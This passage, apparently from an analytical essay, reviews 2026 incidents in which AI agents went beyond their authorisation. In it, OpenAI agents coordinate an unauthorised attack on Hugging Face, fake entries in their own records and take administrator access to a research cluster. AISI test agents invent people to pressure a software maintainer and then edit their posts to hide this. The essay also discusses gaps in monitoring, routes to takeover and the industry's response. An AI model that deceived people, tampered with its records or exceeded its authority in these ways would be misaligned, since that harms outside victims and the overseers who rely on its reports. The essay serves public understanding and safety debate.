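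Many agents wrote that the attack lay outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase quickly joined in. OpenAI describes one that stopped because it recognised that nobody had authorised the attack, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few did withdraw. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied. In all the transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

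These agents understood their instructions well enough to write that they were breaking them, although Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had expected in 2023 that a language model's grasp of what people mean would protect it from reward hacking. The agents' readable reasoning, another reason for optimism in 2023, worked better as a safeguard because investigators could use it to work out motives they would otherwise have had to guess, though only after the attack.

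In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the internal model, and they had so much material that they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had joined the attack. They noticed that Sol tended to adopt the perspective of the agent it was reading about, so their account may be too charitable to the agents. They also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

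### The other cases

After reviewing its records, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* adds that Meta disclosed a similar incident. Siasat's *The AI race is the danger, say the people who built it* summarises one of the Anthropic cases, in which an agent released a malicious file that 15 real systems installed within an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the agent then entered the company's database.

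The clearest figures come from the *Incident Report* of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The report covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in late July. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The one-in-five rate is less reliable than it looks because most of the actions belonged to one line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

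In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of actual harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and by an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

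News broke in September that OpenAI agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. NDTV reports that they made 15,000 edits. Some agents posed as the site's administrator, and according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for months. OpenAI later disclosed six more instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

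### Lax security or misaligned agents

Some computer scientists attributed these incidents more to the companies than to AI. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* quotes Vishal Misra of Columbia University, who says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that OpenAI's containment was extremely lax. He says they communicated because OpenAI had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face case negligence.

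OpenAI's own findings support much of this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how much that mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such missed signals. OpenAI's software for checking models' reasoning for signs of trouble wasn't running during these tests. OpenAI estimates it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. When OpenAI repeated the exercise with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

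Misra is also partly right about the training. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams on a shared task, and it thinks the habit spread to agents that weren't permitted to talk to each other. Misra treats this as a reason for calm, but it need not be, because people who worry about misaligned AI describe the same problem, in which a company rewards one behaviour and gets a related one it never wanted. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

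Poor containment explains the AISI results less well. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they had nothing to escape from, yet they still deceived strangers. A mistake in the prompt led some of them to believe, wrongly, that the task had no legitimate solution, but others were deceptive even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI concedes that it had switched off the developers' filters and hadn't told the agents what not to do online. It also can't say how far the agents understood that the people they were writing to were real.

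Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that capable AI wouldn't necessarily escape human control. The Indian Express reports that the incidents led them to revise some of their assumptions, because companies had neglected basic controls more than they expected and agents had become better at exploiting weak ones. They still don't think humans are losing control, because the agents were working on tasks people had given them, people could intervene, and the agents showed little sign of lasting goals.

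The Indian Express argues that weak containment calls for better security, and badly specified objectives call for better training. The case for slowing AI development, it says, becomes much stronger only if agents start to defeat serious attempts to control them. Whether they had already done so depends on what counts as a serious attempt. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got past it by finding flaws nobody knew about, so negligence alone doesn't explain what happened. But OpenAI had left its best monitoring switched off, so it hadn't made its most serious attempt to control them.

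### The word "rogue"

Newspapers mostly called these agents "rogue", and several critics objected to the word. Techdirt calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The Cambridge researcher Eryk Salvaggio makes a similar point about "deceptive" and "scheming", which attribute intentions the behaviour may not show. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

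Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, is more concerned about who gets the blame. She told The Indian Express that companies call a system autonomous when the harm is spectacular and a tool when it is mundane, and that both descriptions move responsibility away from them. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for what their agents do, intended or not. That seems right, because OpenAI, not the agents, chose the model, the impossible tasks and which safeguards to leave out.

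The objection is weaker when applied to the danger itself, because the classical argument never depended on a machine rebelling. Bostrom's paperclip counter does what its makers asked, but far too thoroughly. The New Indian Express quotes the engineer K. Ramarao Kanneganti, who wants to show that nobody needs to imagine evil intentions. He describes an agent that has to clean a house and may enter only through the front door. If the door is locked, an old system stops, a better one looks for a spare key, and a still better one tries another way in. His example is a good argument against the word "rogue", but it also illustrates what worried Omohundro and Bostrom, since an agent could break in simply to finish the cleaning.

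### Compared with the classical scenario

The incidents match some steps of the old takeover scenario much better than others. After co-authoring the investigation, Cotra described in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) how a similar group of agents could go further.

| Classical scenario | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Cotra's route to a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| One system pursues a goal | Hundreds of agents pursue a passing score | A group of agents pursues its own interests |
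| Its capabilities outrun everyone else's | Agents pool their work, but the models stay the same | The company builds better models and the group draws them in |
| It hides its aims until it can win | Agents try to fool a scorer and rarely hide from people | The group hides inside the company and weakens its monitoring |
| It seizes decisive power | No bid for lasting power | The group seizes power once governments and armies depend on AI |

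The match is closest in how the agents pursued goals. They kept going for days despite obstacles, and some acquired things because they were generally useful. OpenAI found that they stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for access, credentials and information that might help the group. Investigators classified the motives of 100 agents, and 66 showed this broader interest. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it appeared in language models, which optimists had expected not to show it.

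The underlying goal still came from the test, but the message board partly made up for the agents' lack of memory between runs. Agents whose budgets were running out left notes on it for successors, and a later group of agents rediscovered it after 13 July and adopted its conventions. A project could therefore outlast every agent that worked on it, though this one was only about cheating.

Nothing like an intelligence explosion took place. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout and depended on OpenAI not to stop them. Early on 12 July a large share of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process had shut them down. The attack faded, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

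Concealment is the hardest link to judge. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The fakes that investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents wanted to fool the scorer and hardly thought about human readers, though people would have relied on the same records. Cotra says that they "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky", and thinks they easily could have been if they had cared about human investigators. The AISI agent that edited its posts was already hiding something from people, though only to finish a task. None of these agents first behaved well for a long time, as a treacherous turn requires.

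Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The operation could then recruit the company's newer models and grow as people handed over more work. The 50% is an impression that can't be checked. Her forecast also depends on agents wanting to keep their group alive for its own sake, which the July agents showed no sign of wanting. She assumes this motive would come from another jump in ambition and deceptiveness as large as the last one, but one jump is weak evidence that a second will follow. OpenAI's agents did get partway to the position she describes when they obtained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters between 13 and 19 July.

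Takeover returned in this argument in a different form. Bostrom imagined a single system that had to take over on its own. In Cotra's version, the AI company makes the agents more capable through automated research, and society gives them power by delegating more and more to AI, much as in gradual disempowerment. The agents only have to stay undetected long enough. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quoted by NDTV, likewise thinks the greatest threat may be huge colluding swarms of "semi-intelligent AI" rather than one superintelligence.

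### What the industry did

A week after OpenAI admitted its role, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which said that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece 2026). Over 1,000 people signed it. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing "automated AI development". The letter is weak evidence that the attack changed anyone's mind, because its stated subject was automated AI research and it may have been in preparation before the attack became public.

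OpenAI's response is better evidence because it was expensive. The company quarantined the internal model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said its models were reaching a level of capability "that could allow for real loss of control".

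OpenAI also announced that software must now monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers all tool use. The most serious alerts go to staff, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown. It is also changing its rewards so that a model earns credit for recognising an impossible task and stopping.

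These rules start from a model's general level of capability and then rely on monitoring its behaviour, whereas the April 2025 framework tested for particular dangerous abilities. Nobody now has to describe the path to catastrophe first, which partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI defended only against dangers it could spell out in advance. But the rules don't restore autonomy as a tracked category, and the monitoring works only as long as models' written reasoning remains a fair guide to their behaviour.

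AISI drew similar lessons about its own tests. It will watch evaluations while they run, assume from the start that a capable model may overstep, and require testers to justify internet access.

### A warning about the internet

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked the whole industry to slow down. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, connects his argument directly to the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, which ABC Color's *Director ejecutivo de Anthropic pide desaceleración inmediata* (2026) sets out:

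- independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of employees
- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, agreed between companies and with exemptions from competition law
- international agreements, including with authoritarian states, on matters such as how fast AI may improve itself.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei thought slowing down could give researchers one or two more years to work on alignment. He also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over China as possible, which limited how far they could slow down without an agreement.

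His warning is milder than the phrase "take over the entire internet" suggests. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is about the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's 2025 framework. A botnet would cripple much infrastructure and people would then try to remove it, whereas Bostrom's machine would have ended human control of the future. Amodei did expect the damage to grow if AI became more powerful without safeguards.

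John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Gulf News that even this was unlikely soon. The best models need huge data centres, which few places have, so they can't copy themselves across the world's computers. That is a strong objection to fears of a model that spreads like a virus, but a weaker one to fears of a botnet, because the hijacked machines would only have to run small programs while the agents directing them stayed in a data centre, though someone could then switch it off. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technological risks, replies that agents might rent computers from a company that didn't know what it was hosting. So Amodei's scenario seems to depend less on how well agents can hack than on whether they can find a steady supply of computing power that nobody notices, whereas the July agents relied on OpenAI for theirs.

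Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful products. The stunt theory is hard to maintain, because Hugging Face detected and reported the intrusion before OpenAI admitted anything, and OpenAI gave over a thousand transcripts to outside investigators who took no payment from it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic (RMF24's *Szef Anthropic ostrzega świat*). His charge concerns the remedy, and he has a point, since the leading companies would help write the rules on pace.

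### What stayed on the list

The newer worries remained. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei's list of dangers, which starts with losing control of AI systems, followed by cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. In June he had put autonomy behind the cyber and biological risks. In its post on the attack, OpenAI also warns that people may soon use the same abilities on purpose. Two days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic published a report on the misuse of Claude, including an operation with about 300 fake influencer accounts that it linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. AISI says that harm may now come from agents that exceed their authority inside a laboratory, as well as from deliberate misuse.

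Addition therefore fits the record best, at least for companies and evaluators. Emphasis did eventually follow capability, but not in step with it. Agents improved steadily through 2025 and early 2026, while OpenAI demoted autonomy and Amodei still ranked it behind other risks. Attention then jumped within weeks of a public attack. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the attack was new and asks why it made such an impression. Models had cheated on tests and left their test environments before, but this attack had a well-known victim outside the company, and investigators later reported hundreds of attacking agents. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the attack a turning point less than a week after OpenAI disclosed it and a month before the investigators published the number of agents.

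Politicians seem to have taken less notice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited Congress after the attack. When reporters asked whether it had come up, he answered "not really", according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours now presents the incident as a case of people losing control of AI agents. Its page *'Warning shots' for AI* says the attack "still has not gotten the attention it deserves".
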